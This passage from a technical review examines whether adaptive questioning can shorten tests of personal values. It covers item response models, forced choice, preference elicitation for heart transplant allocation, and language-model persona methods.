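Hol and colleagues considered 0.4 the best target because it needed only 33% of the items and the scores still correlated at .95 with the full estimates. At 0.3 the saving mostly disappeared, and 30% of the students answered every item in the bank. People with extreme scores tended to need more items than people with scores near the middle.

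The correlations in the table are inflated because the short and full estimates share answers, so Hol and colleagues also correlated the scores with 33 other scales from the same questionnaire. They concluded that the pattern held up well, which was true on average, but the correlation with achievement fell from .54 with all 36 items to .40 at the 0.4 target, and the one with orderliness fell from .32 to .20. If the shorter test had only added random noise, its correlation of .95 with the full estimate would imply values of about .52 and .30. The most discriminating adjectives probably cover a narrower part of dominance, so the short test measured something slightly different. A bank as mixed as the conservation one could have the same problem.

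### Live trials

Hol and Mellenbergh ran a randomized experiment in which pupils answered a school attitude questionnaire on paper, on a computer in the usual order, or on a computer in adaptive order. The adaptive group answered every item, so the researchers could apply six stopping rules afterwards. The test format had small effects on raw scores and small to medium effects on the estimated traits. Correlations with school marks generally fell slightly as the test became less precise.

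The most detailed live comparison of adaptive and fixed questions measured political knowledge. Montgomery and Cutler recruited 820 people online and randomly gave them either ten fixed questions or ten adaptively chosen ones. Everyone then answered the other 54 questions in the bank. The researchers treated each person's score on all 64 questions as their true score and checked how close the estimate was after three, five, seven and ten questions.

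The adaptive scores were closer at every test length. Six adaptive questions did better than ten fixed ones, which is where the 40% figure comes from. The difference was largest for people who knew very little or a great deal, though the sample included few of them. After five fixed questions, 21% of respondents were tied for the highest or lowest score, compared with 5% after five adaptive questions.

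Someone who knows an obscure fact usually knows the famous ones too, so a fixed test of five questions, ranging from easy to hard, divides people into little more than six groups. Five adaptive questions can produce up to 32 different answer patterns, and people actually give many of them. Montgomery and Cutler's simulation shows this difference without randomness in the answers, because its respondents say yes whenever a yes is more likely than not. Real people are less consistent, so a real adaptive test can't separate them as cleanly.

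The evidence is mixed on Montgomery and Cutler's further claim that the adaptive scores are better predictors. The adaptive scores explained more of the variation in interest in politics (26% against 20% for the fixed test) and attention to the news (21% against 17%), but less of the variation in how often people discuss politics (19% against 23%). Moving from the lowest to the highest adaptive score also went with a rise of 2.08 points on a four-point question about interest in politics, compared with 1.31 points for the fixed test. The share of variation explained is a fairer measure, because the adaptive scores varied more and their lowest and highest scores may be further apart.

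Unlike political knowledge questions, questions about values have no right answers. Right-wing authoritarianism is more similar to values because it combines submission to authority, conventional attitudes and intolerance of outsiders, and so overlaps with conservation. Montgomery and Rossiter randomly assigned 1,335 people to answer either five adaptive items from a 30-item scale or the five fixed items that the American National Election Study had used. Everyone then completed the rest of the scale.

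The adaptive items were better at distinguishing among people at the extremes, particularly those with very low authoritarianism. The fixed items gave these people similar scores, which made the relationship between authoritarianism and racism look stronger than it did with the full scale. A short values test could cause similar errors if it failed to separate people who merely dislike tradition from those who reject it completely.

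### Against a well-chosen short form

An adaptive test should beat a fixed test whose questions suit nobody in particular. The best fixed test of the same length is harder to beat. Montgomery and Cutler chose their ten fixed questions carefully, but they chose them to span the whole range of difficulty, whereas a fixed test can concentrate on the middle, where most people are. When two questions performed similarly, they took the one closer to the questions in national surveys.

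The published parameters for all 64 questions make it possible to calculate how much this matters. The table gives the total information from ten questions for two respondents.

| Ten questions | Average respondent | Respondent 1.5 standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test used in the trial | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fixed test with the ten best questions for an average respondent | 6.4 | 2.9 |
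| Adaptive test that aims perfectly from the start | 6.4 | 7.9 |

For an average respondent, the best fixed test gives as much information as a perfect adaptive one. Five well-chosen fixed questions would match the ten used in the trial. Much of the 40% saving for such people therefore comes from dropping badly placed questions, which doesn't require an adaptive test. But for someone well below average, an adaptive test could give more than twice as much information as the same fixed test. In a normal distribution, about 13% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Adaptive testing is mainly useful to researchers who care about measuring those people, such as committed traditionalists or people who care unusually little about others.

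With rating items, the advantage is smaller still. On the dominance scale, the quickest way to reach a standard error of 0.4 for an average student is to ask about the 11 most informative adjectives, and a fixed form could consist of those same 11. Montgomery and Cutler themselves warn that adaptive tests may offer only limited advantages for ratings, and they leave the question to later research.

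An adaptive rating test may not vary its questions much between respondents. The guide to catSurv shows four example sessions, each with four statements from a 20-item bank on agreeableness. The program used only seven different statements across the four sessions. One statement appeared in every session, and two respondents got the same four.

Direct comparisons with short forms do find some gain. In *Computerized-adaptive testing versus short forms for pediatric inflammatory bowel disease*, four-item adaptive tests generally had smaller errors than four-item short forms of the same health questionnaires. But scores from all the versions correlated at .90 to .99, and the adaptive and fixed four-item tests placed similar shares of children at the bottom of the scale. The gain was larger in *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module*, which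 measured knowledge, as the political test did. Six to seven adaptive items were as precise as a ten-item short form.

### When the goal is a recommendation

A test can save more questions if it doesn't need an accurate score. Voting advice applications are websites that typically ask people a few dozen questions about policies and recommend the party or candidate whose answers are closest to theirs. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on adaptive versions, which balance the number of questions against the accuracy of the recommendation.

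Suppose the two parties closest to a voter agree on taxes but disagree on immigration. More questions about taxes would improve the estimate of the voter's economic views without changing the recommendation, so the program should ask about immigration. A value test could work the same way if its only purpose were to find someone's most important value. It could stop asking about stimulation once it was clear that another value mattered more to the person.

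The shortcut makes the result depend heavily on the designer's choices. Research on the Swiss application Smartvote, which the same survey describes, found that seemingly small changes in how the site measures similarity can substantially change its recommendations. The choice of questions also determines which disagreements count. Answers collected for one recommendation may be of little use for anything else, because the questions didn't cover values that had no effect on that recommendation.

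### What a profile of ten values costs

A full profile needs a reasonably precise estimate of every value. Suppose each value has a variance of 1 in the population and the researcher wants a reliability of r. The answers must then provide

J = r / (1 − r)

units of information about each value, in addition to the 1 unit that the prior provides. For a reliability of .8, J is 4. This isn't an especially strict standard. It gives a standard error of 0.45 for each value, and if the errors are independent, about 0.63 for the difference between two values.

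A yes/no item provides at most a²/4 units of information, where a is the item's discrimination, so reaching J units for one value takes at least 4J/a² items. With J = 4, that is four items if a is 2 and 16 if a is 1. Measuring ten uncorrelated values would therefore take 40 to 160 questions, even if the program matched every question perfectly to the person.

Under the graded response model, a rating item's information can't exceed a²/3, however many options it has. That is only a third more than a perfectly aimed yes/no item with the same discrimination provides. The six-point portrait from the previous section has a discrimination of 1.5, so its limit is 0.75, and it already reaches 0.70.

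Discrimination matters much more, and it varies a lot between real items. In catSurv's agreeableness bank, it ranges from 0.85 to 1.82 and averages about 1.2. At that average, a six-point item with the same boundaries as the portrait provides only 0.46 units.

Correlations between values reduce the number of questions a test needs. As a simple model of Schwartz's circle, suppose that ten evenly spaced values correlate at .6 times the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours then correlate at about .5 and opposites at −.6. A test that uses these correlations needs about 3.1 units per value instead of 4.

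| Type of item | Questions for ten uncorrelated values | Questions with the circle's correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, a = 1 | 160 | 126 |
| Yes/no, a = 2 | 40 | 31 |
| Six-point rating, a = 1.2 | 88 | 69 |
| Six-point rating, a = 1.5 | 57 | 45 |

These are minimum figures for someone who is average on every value. Real answers from the dominance study provide a check. Its target of 0.5 corresponds to 4 units of information, and students needed 6.8 items on average to reach it. Ten uncorrelated scales of that quality would take about 68 items, which is longer than any value questionnaire in common use. Researchers would also have to write and calibrate ten banks of 36 items each, or 360 items in total.

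An adaptive test therefore can't measure ten values to this standard with a few questions. It may not be much shorter than a fixed questionnaire with equally good items. For someone who is average on a value, a fixed set of well-centred portraits is about as informative as an adaptive one. For someone two standard deviations from average, each of those fixed portraits provides 0.51 units of information instead of 0.70. An adaptive test with suitable items could save that person roughly a quarter of the questions about that value, but few people are that extreme on many values at once.

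The researcher can also accept a rougher profile. With one portrait per value and a discrimination of 1.5, ten questions give a reliability of about .41. Using the circle's correlations in the scoring raises this to .55, which would otherwise take about 17 questions. But a fixed ten-item questionnaire scored with the same model would benefit just as much.

Measuring fewer traits saves even more questions. The four higher-order groups would need about 23 portraits, assuming the same discrimination and ignoring correlations. That is probably optimistic, because items that cover a broad group tend to have lower discriminations. Measuring only one trait loses too much. In *VISTA* (2026), a one-trait adaptive test on World Values Survey answers never achieved more than 40.8% of the improvement in prediction possible with a person's full set of answers.

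These figures all assume that each question is about only one value. A question that makes people choose between two values provides information about both, but only about how they compare.

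## Should people rate values, rank them or judge dilemmas?

The best format depends on what a researcher wants to know. Ratings give the most information per question and can show that someone cares about nearly everything, but people use rating scales in different ways. Choices between two values show which one matters more but reveal little about how much either matters. Choices between concrete outcomes can give fairly precise weights for one decision, such as who should get a donor heart, but it is hard to infer general values from them. An adaptive test can pick better questions within a format, but it can't recover information the format doesn't collect.

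### When everything is important

Researchers usually correct for differences in how people use the scale by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new 20-item values scale that the European Social Survey introduced in its 2025–26 round. Two invented respondents, Marta and Jonas, rate six of the new portraits from 1 to 6, with 6 meaning "very much like me".

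| What is important to the person | Marta | Jonas | Marta, centred | Jonas, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following traditions | 5 | 4 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Being safe | 6 | 3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Developing their own opinions | 6 | 3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Being very successful | 5 | 2 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Being wealthy | 4 | 1 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Helping people close to them | 6 | 5 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Average | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

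Marta's ratings are higher on all six items. After centring, Jonas scores higher on tradition and on helping people close to him, because those two ratings stand out from his others. Centring changes the comparison between Marta and Jonas but not the order of values within each person. It also can't separate the three values Marta rated six. She may care far more about safety than about her own opinions, but she had no higher rating to give.

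*Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* instructs researchers to centre each person's scores on their average rating of all 20 or all ten portraits, or to control for that average statistically. Both methods assume that everyone answered the same items, which isn't true in an adaptive test. Suppose the test stops after four items. If Marta rates tradition, safety, opinions and helping, her average is 5.75 and her centred tradition score is −0.75. If she rates tradition, opinions, success and wealth, her average is 5.0 and her centred tradition score is 0. Her values and her rating of each item are the same in both cases, but her score differs by 0.75, which is nearly the standard deviation of tradition scores among the Israeli students described earlier (0.81).

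A large item bank makes this worse. The program selects statements that a person neither fully accepts nor fully rejects, so people who agree a lot get stronger statements. Their ratings then move towards the middle of the scale, and an enthusiastic respondent's average rating ends up close to a lukewarm respondent's.

A test designer could ask everyone the same few items from around Schwartz's circle and centre each person's ratings on their average for those items alone, but some of those questions would add little information. The designer could instead estimate θ for every value and then subtract the person's average θ. These estimates are comparable even when people answer different items. But shrinkage pulls the values with few answers towards the population average, so the profile would look flatter than it is.

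Whether researchers should centre ratings at all is also uncertain. Schwartz recommends it because he thinks behaviour depends on the trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016) object in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that someone with a high average rating may really be more guided by values in general. In the 2012 European Social Survey, people's average value rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life and at .24 with feeling positive about themselves. Centring reversed the sign of some correlations. For example, the correlation between security and a sense of direction changed from .07 to −.08. Correlations with religiousness hardly changed.

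The evidence for Borg and Bardi's reading is at most suggestive, because people who readily pick the positive end of a scale would do so for questions about well-being too, and this alone could produce the correlations. Rudnev (2021) simulated the problem in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*. When a common tendency affected all of a person's ratings, centring usually gave more accurate value scores, but not when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. He concludes that no general advice is possible. Researchers can't tell from real data which case applies, because a shared answering style and a real concern for many values both produce positive correlations between ratings.

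### Statements people can reject for two reasons

The graded response model and its yes/no counterpart are dominance models, in which agreement always rises with θ. They suit strong statements, such as one about never breaking rules, but not moderate ones like "Some customs are worth keeping." Someone who wants to abolish all customs will reject that statement, and someone who wants to keep all of them may reject it too. A dominance model would count both rejections as signs of low traditionalism.

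In an ideal-point model, agreement is most likely when the person's position matches the statement's and falls off in both directions. According to *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, psychologists first developed dominance models for abilities and ideal-point models for attitudes and similar traits. The most common ideal-point model today is the generalized graded unfolding model. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* gives its general form, which for a yes/no item reduces to

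P(agree) = (e^(a(d − τ)) + e^(a(2d − τ))) / (1 + e^(3ad) + e^(a(d − τ)) + e^(a(2d − τ)))

Here d is the person's θ minus the statement's location, a is the discrimination, and τ is a threshold that sets the width of the zone of agreement. In the denominator, the 1 represents people who disagree because they are below the statement, and e^(3ad) represents those who disagree because they are above it. With a = 2 and τ = −1, someone exactly at the statement's location agrees 88% of the time. Someone one unit away in either direction agrees 53% of the time, and someone two units away agrees 12% of the time.

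*Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested which kind of model fits value items better. In the study, 1,893 American students rated the importance of 64 goals in dealing with other people, such as feeling connected to them. The ideal-point model fitted better. For 61 of the 64 items, the fitted curve rose to a peak and then fell.

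Most of these items, though, peaked more than two standard deviations from the average, where there are few people. Only 18 peaked closer to the middle. The two methods ranked high scorers differently, but overall they did not differ in how well their scores predicted other measures of personality and motives. So the standard model is probably good enough for a questionnaire of strongly worded items. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* recommends ideal-point models for social and political attitudes, where intermediate statements often mean something, but notes that dominance models are easier to estimate.

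Portrait questionnaires may be a special case because they ask how similar the person described is to the respondent. A fervent traditionalist could truthfully rate a mildly traditional portrait as "not like me". The European Social Survey's items mostly avoid this problem with wording that is hard to exceed, such as "very successful" or "never". The problem is more likely in an adaptive bank, which needs statements of many strengths to suit people at different positions.

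Ideal points also make adaptive testing harder. Under a dominance model, the program follows a "no" with a weaker statement. Under an ideal-point model, a person who says "no" could be on either side of the statement, so the answer doesn't show whether the next one should be weaker or stronger. McMillan (2019) studied this in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment* by replaying the answers of 1,724 online workers to 111 items about conscientiousness. In some conditions the program started with one item, and in others it started with two or three, including one on each side of the average. The table gives the correlation between the short test's estimate and the estimate from all 111 items.

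| Test | 6 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | .676 | .687 |
| Adaptive, starting with one item | .676 | .699 |
| Adaptive, starting with two items | .750 | .776 |

Starting with two items solved most of the problem, because two answers together usually show which side the person is on. However, the fixed test was a weak comparison, because McMillan chose its items only for their high discrimination, and their locations were so similar that doubling the test's length hardly helped. A fixed test with items spread along the scale might have closed much of the gap.

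### Making people choose

Forced choice prevents people from calling everything important. Respondents typically see two statements, such as "I follow traditions" and "I want to be very successful", and pick the one that is more like them. The simplest scoring method gives one point to the value that the chosen statement expresses.

If a test pairs each of ten values with every other value once, it has 45 questions, and every respondent's points add up to 45, so nobody can score high on everything. A passionate person and an indifferent one with the same order of priorities get identical scores. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a person's values only with each other. Someone who scores 8 for tradition usually prefers it to their other values, but doesn't necessarily care about it more than someone who scores 6.

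The fixed total also distorts statistics. If all ten scores have the same spread, their correlations with one another must average −1/9, or −.11, whatever people value. Centred ratings have the same property, because they always add up to zero.

Thurstonian item response theory, which the psychologist Anna Brown and a colleague introduced in 2011, is a way around this. It treats each statement as having a certain appeal to the respondent, who picks the one that appeals more at that moment. If statement i measures value A and statement k measures value B, then

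P(choose i) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i · θ_A − λ_k · θ_B) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

The μ terms are the statements' average appeal, and the λ terms, called loadings, measure how strongly that appeal depends on the value. The ψ² terms are the random variation in appeal, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

The loadings determine whether the model can recover absolute levels. If they are equal, the choice depends only on the difference between θ_A and θ_B, so raising both by the same amount changes nothing. Suppose instead that statement i has a loading of 0.8 and the other statement 0.6, the statements are equally appealing on average, and the denominator is 1. Someone one standard deviation above average on both values picks statement i 58% of the time, and someone one below average on both picks it 42% of the time. The answers therefore give some information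 about how much the person cares overall, but about 49 times less than they give about the difference between the two values.

Mixing positive and negative statements would help. With loadings of 0.8 and −0.6, the same two people would pick statement i 92% and 8% of the time. But respondents who want to look good will avoid a negative statement about a value, such as "Other people's problems mean little to me". All 20 items in the European Social Survey's scale are positive. If a researcher paired these items, the scores would show people's priorities fairly well, but the estimates of how much they care overall would depend heavily on the prior.

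In *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items*, Lin, Brown and Williams (2022) tried an adaptive version with real respondents. They recruited people through a website for practising job assessments and kept 1,150 after removing careless and repeated entries. Each person answered 120 pairs of adjectives measuring six personality traits. Some took an adaptive test, and others took a fixed test made of the best pairs for a person who is average on every trait. The researchers also varied how closely the two adjectives in a pair had to match in appeal. The table shows the average standard errors with the looser matching.

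| Trait | Adaptive | Optimized fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| Emotionality | 0.502 | 0.516 |
| Extraversion | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Agreeableness | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.449 | 0.452 |
| Openness to experience | 0.605 | 0.615 |

The largest improvement, for emotionality, was about 6% more information. At shorter lengths the adaptive test had no notable advantage, so adapting the questions may not help much when measuring values with only a few choices. Lin and colleagues suggest that the program's early estimates were too unreliable to guide its selection of questions, since a choice between two adjectives carries less information than a detailed rating. People with unusual profiles gained more from the adaptive test.

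Earlier simulations found that adaptive forced-choice tests could be half as long as non-adaptive ones, but Lin and colleagues point out that such studies usually compared adaptive tests with randomly chosen questions. Their own study may underestimate the benefit of adaptive selection in long tests, because each person saw 240 of the 279 adjectives in the bank, which left the program little to choose from towards the end. That can't explain why adaptive selection didn't help early on, when nearly the whole bank was available.

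Forced choice also takes many questions. After 120 pairs measuring only six traits, the errors still correspond to reliabilities between about .63 and .84. A compromise that needs fewer questions is to have people pick their most and least important values from a list before rating all of them. They then spread their ratings out more, though everyone has to see the whole list.

### Choosing between outcomes

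Instead of asking about values directly, a researcher can describe two outcomes and ask which is better. Suppose a town must choose between flood plans that differ in how many homes they protect and how much of the historic centre they preserve. The standard model gives each plan a utility,

u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where x lists the plan's features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and w lists the weights that the person puts on them. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Someone who prefers plan x to plan y must have weights for which w · (x − y) > 0, so the choice rules out all other weights.

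Plan A scores 0.8 on homes and 0.4 on the historic centre, and plan B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If a resident picks A, her weight on homes must be above 0.5. The program then offers plan C (0.6 and 0.4) and plan D (0.5 and 0.7), which are equally good for someone with a weight of 0.75. If she picks D, her weight is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question can halve the range again.

With more features, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts off part of it with a flat boundary called a cutting plane. Market researchers use the same idea to learn which product features customers want. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) recommends cutting through the centre of the region, so that both answers are about equally likely, and at a right angle to its longest axis, because the weights are most uncertain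 in that direction. In the paper's simulations, the method did particularly well when people differed a lot and answered accurately.

A similar method uses a sample of plausible models instead of a geometric region. The program keeps, for example, 100 sets of weights that fit the answers so far and looks for two outcomes that the sets rank differently. If half the sets rank each outcome first, either answer rules out 50 of them. With a 95 to 5 split, about 90 remain on average. The sets should also give the two outcomes clearly different scores, because if all of them score the outcomes nearly equally, the person will probably see little difference too, and the answer will be mostly noise.

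With strict cutting, one careless answer can permanently exclude the person's true weights. Practical methods therefore allow a margin of error. They take a preference for x over y to mean only that x is not much worse than y, so each answer rules out fewer possible weights.

### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies of organ allocation asked people which of two patients should come first, or which patient characteristics matter more. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, they argue that such questions confuse means with ends, and that people should judge what the whole system achieves. Participants therefore compared pairs of hypothetical national results, each described by six measures,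 and could say that a pair was too close to call.

The program asked up to 30 questions using cutting planes. If the weights were still too uncertain, it switched to a method called sieving. The participant ranked a small random sample of results by comparing them, and the program used this ranking to rule out candidates for the participant's favourite from a list of millions. In simulations with error-free answers, high precision took more than 100 questions with sieving alone, up to about 50 with cutting planes alone, and fewer still with the two combined. A rival method was about as quick, but its estimates became much less accurate when the simulated answers contained errors.

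The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered 17 to 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, who answered only 8.3 questions on average. Nobody answered a fixed set of questions for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many questions the adaptive method saved with real people.

Everyone then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the pairs that participants found too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers. Language models that received both the choices and the explanations predicted at most 79.2%, only four fewer of the 130 answers.

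| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | .37 | .17 |
| Patients surviving a year on the waiting list | .28 | .20 |
| Patients getting a transplant within a year | .12 | .09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | .10 | .16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | .09 | .08 |
| Distance the heart travels | .04 | .04 |

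Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The policy achieved 95% of the utility of an ideal policy that knew every donor and patient in advance, compared with 66% for current US practice.

Most of this improvement didn't require asking people about their values in detail. A simple rule achieved 92% by giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. The elicited weights mattered more for who received the hearts. Under the new policy, 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients got a transplant, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule and 58.8% under current practice. The 95% figure depends on the weights being right, because the researchers used the same weights to train and score the policy, and no participant judged the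 finished policy.

### From weights to values

Weights depend on the range of each scale, so a weight of .09 for disadvantaged patients doesn't show that the participants cared little about equality. In the flood example, suppose a score of 1 for homes means protecting 100 homes, and a resident's weights are 0.6 for homes and 0.4 for the historic centre. If the town redefines a score of 1 as 200 homes, her weights become 0.75 and 0.25, although she would make the same choices.

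People can also have the same weights for different reasons. One resident may want to save the historic centre because she values tradition, and another because he owns a hotel there. Someone might give weight to years of life gained because they care about every patient equally or because they dislike waste. Factual beliefs affect the answers too. A participant who doubts that changing the transplant rate would do much for poor patients might give the rate a low weight despite caring a lot about poverty.

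Values with no matching feature go unmeasured. The heart study described only overall results, so participants couldn't express the view that whoever has waited longest should come first, or that a doctor should never pass over a dying patient to improve an average. The linear formula also can't represent a strict limit, such as refusing any policy that leaves a particular group below a minimum, because it lets enough of one good thing make up for a loss of any other. Zilberstein and colleagues chose linear utilities partly because they proved that finding the best outcome for people with arbitrary preferences can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features.

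The weights are still more useful than a general values score for decisions about heart allocation, because they predict choices between the outcomes at stake. To infer general values from dilemmas, researchers would have to vary the setting, for example by asking about equality in hospitals, schools and taxation, and check whether a person's weights followed the same pattern in each. At 40 comparisons per setting, three settings would take 120 questions, about twice as many as Schwartz's longest questionnaire.

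## Can a language model shorten the test further?

Language models can make a short adaptive test slightly better at predicting a person's other answers, and can spare researchers from calibrating every question. But there is little evidence so far that they measure values accurately with fewer questions. The best results come mainly from knowing how people's answers correlate, which researchers can learn from ordinary survey data. Conversational tests have fewer formal questions but can take longer than a questionnaire.

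### Simulated people instead of calibration data

Wang and colleagues replace most of the calibration work with a language model's predictions. They started from 2,058 personas, profiles of real Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, psychology and behaviour. For each persona and each of 91 survey questions, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimate how likely that person was to choose each of four answers. This produced about 187,000 sets of probabilities, which the researchers can store before anyone takes the survey.

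A conventional test asks where a person stands on a scale, whereas this one asks which persona the person resembles. The program gives every persona a starting probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer:

P(j | answers) ∝ P(j) · μ_j(answer 1) · μ_j(answer 2) · …

Here P(j) is the starting probability of persona j, and μ_j is the language model's predicted probability that this persona would give that answer. To predict an answer the person hasn't given, the program averages the predictions for all the personas, weighting each by the persona's current probability.

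Suppose there are only three personas, all equally likely at first, and a woman says that religion is very important in her life. The numbers are made up.

| Persona | Chance of saying religion is very important | Probability after she says so | Chance of agreeing that men make better political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout traditionalist | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Occasional churchgoer | 25% | 25% | 30% |
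| Secular professional | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Before her answer, the program would have estimated a 33% chance that she thinks men make better leaders. Now it estimates 50%, although nobody has asked her about politics or women.

The researchers choose target answers to predict. The program looks one step ahead, as conventional tests do, but it asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about those answers instead of about θ. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p · ln p, which is highest when all possible answers are equally likely.

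### What the personas gained on real answers

Wang and colleagues tested the method by replaying answers from the World Values Survey. They picked five of the 91 questions at random as targets, and the program could ask the other 86. They ran the test on 17,692 respondents whose answers had not been used to set up the program.

The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the person's real answer. A program that was certain and right would score 0, and one that gave each of the four answers 25% would score 1.386. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a program that gave the real answer a probability of 1% would score 4.6.

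| Log loss after | 5 questions | 10 | 20 | 50 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, adaptive questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Personas, fixed set chosen in advance | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Conventional adaptive test, three traits | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.006 |

After five questions, the adaptive persona method scored 1.019, and the best conventional adaptive test scored 1.044. Given the large sample, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Converted to probabilities, the scores mean that the persona method gave the real answer a typical probability of 36.1%, compared with 35.2% for the conventional test.

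The same gap looks much bigger when counted in questions, because the conventional test needed between 15 and 20 questions to do as well as the persona method with five. But extra questions hardly improved any of the methods. With all 86 answers, the persona method's typical probability was still only 36.9%.

The comparison also favours the personas somewhat. Their program chose questions to predict these five targets, while the conventional tests chose questions to measure people's general traits. When the persona program asked random questions, it scored 1.033, so more than half of its lead over the conventional test came from its choice of questions. A conventional test designed to predict the same five targets might have narrowed the gap.

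The researchers also used real data from 70,767 other respondents to estimate how common each persona was. This requires only one number per persona, and a researcher can add a new question without calibrating it, whereas a conventional test requires calibration. But the results with real respondents don't show how well the personas would work for a population nobody has surveyed.

### Locking on to a wrong guess

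After 20 questions, the adaptive version scored 0.999 and the fixed set 0.977. The program used the same personas to choose the fixed set, but did so before seeing anyone's answers. The fixed set got worse as it grew from 20 questions to 86. If the personas described people correctly, more answers should on average improve the predictions.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the adaptive program can settle too early on the wrong kind of persona and then choose questions that refine that wrong guess. Suppose the devout woman in the example believes that women make equally good leaders. The program next asks whether she attends services every week. The three personas would say yes with probabilities of 80%, 30% and 5%. She says yes, which raises the devout traditionalist's probability to 88% and lowers the secular professional's to 0.4%, although she shares the secular professional's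 view of women as leaders. The estimated probability that she prefers male leaders rises to 56%.

From then on, the program mostly looks for questions that separate traditionalists from occasional churchgoers. A fixed set of questions would cover other topics regardless of what she had said about religion, so it has more chances to reveal that she fits neither group.

A simulation supports this explanation. When the researchers generated respondents from the personas themselves, so that the model was guaranteed to be correct, the adaptive version was still ahead after 20 questions, at 1.043 against 1.074. They also made the personas more rigid by giving the most likely answer a 90% probability and splitting the remaining 10% among the others. On a sample of 10,000 real respondents, the adaptive version then scored 1.218 after five questions and 1.399 after 20, which is worse than giving every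 answer equal probability. A sensible compromise would be to ask a few fixed questions on different topics before adapting.

### Predicting answers or measuring values

Even a large improvement in log loss wouldn't show that the test measures values better. Someone's answer about trusting the police depends on both how much they value security and how the local police behave. A program could predict the answer fairly well just by working out which country the person lives in. A test could also measure tradition precisely and still predict single answers poorly, because single answers contain a lot of error.

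A researcher could turn the persona method into a value test by giving every persona a tradition score and averaging the scores with the same weights. To check the test, they would need people who had also completed a long value questionnaire, ideally twice. The five targets in the World Values Survey test can't replace that questionnaire, because Wang and colleagues picked them at random rather than for any value they measured.

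### Learning which preferences go together

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a different shortcut in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Their program, CAPE, asks new chatbot users how they like their questions answered. It has already learned from other users' complete profiles that, for example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. CAPE may next ask about formal definitions if a new user dislikes a conversational tone, or about humour if the user likes one.

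The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems. Each problem had 15 possible preferences that CAPE could ask about, but the average user cared about only two to four. After five questions, a language model wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile, and a language model graded how well it suited the user. The researchers scaled the grades so that an answer written with no knowledge of the user scores 0 and one written with complete knowledge scores 100.

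With five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, about five points above the 75.5 scored by asking nothing and assuming that everyone has average preferences. Most of that gain came from the learned connections between preferences. Without them, asking more questions barely improved on the population average. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

Adding a language model to a test doesn't by itself make the questions better. CAPE chooses its questions with a linear regression that has about 12,000 parameters, and this did better than a language model with eight billion parameters that Bose and colleagues had trained to ask questions. The language model averaged 68.5, and on the mathematical problems it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

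CAPE's users were language models playing a role, and they answered more consistently than real people would. Their preferences also concerned the style of an answer, such as tone and level of detail, and these are weak evidence of what someone cares about in life. The statistical idea carries over to values, but a multidimensional adaptive test already uses it. In the earlier calculation for ten values, using the correlations around Schwartz's circle cut the number of questions by a little over a fifth.

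*VISTA* has better evidence, because it uses real answers to the World Values Survey from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain. The program is trained to summarize a person's answers in 32 numbers. It asks the question predicted to give the most information about the person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question is predicted to give less than a set fraction of the information predicted for the first. It stopped after roughly ten questions, or 6% of the questionnaire, and achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction possible with all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42%.

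That is the strongest result so far for a much shorter test, though the improvement it had to preserve was limited. The underlying profile's predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate when they used a person's own answers instead of someone else's. In a separate survey of 858 Americans, answers to 18 statements about what the world is like improved predictions of people's opinions by two points. *VISTA* also reduces most questions to two possible answers, so it predicts whether someone calls religion important, not how important it is to them. As with the personas, the program used answers people had already given, and nobody took the shorter test.

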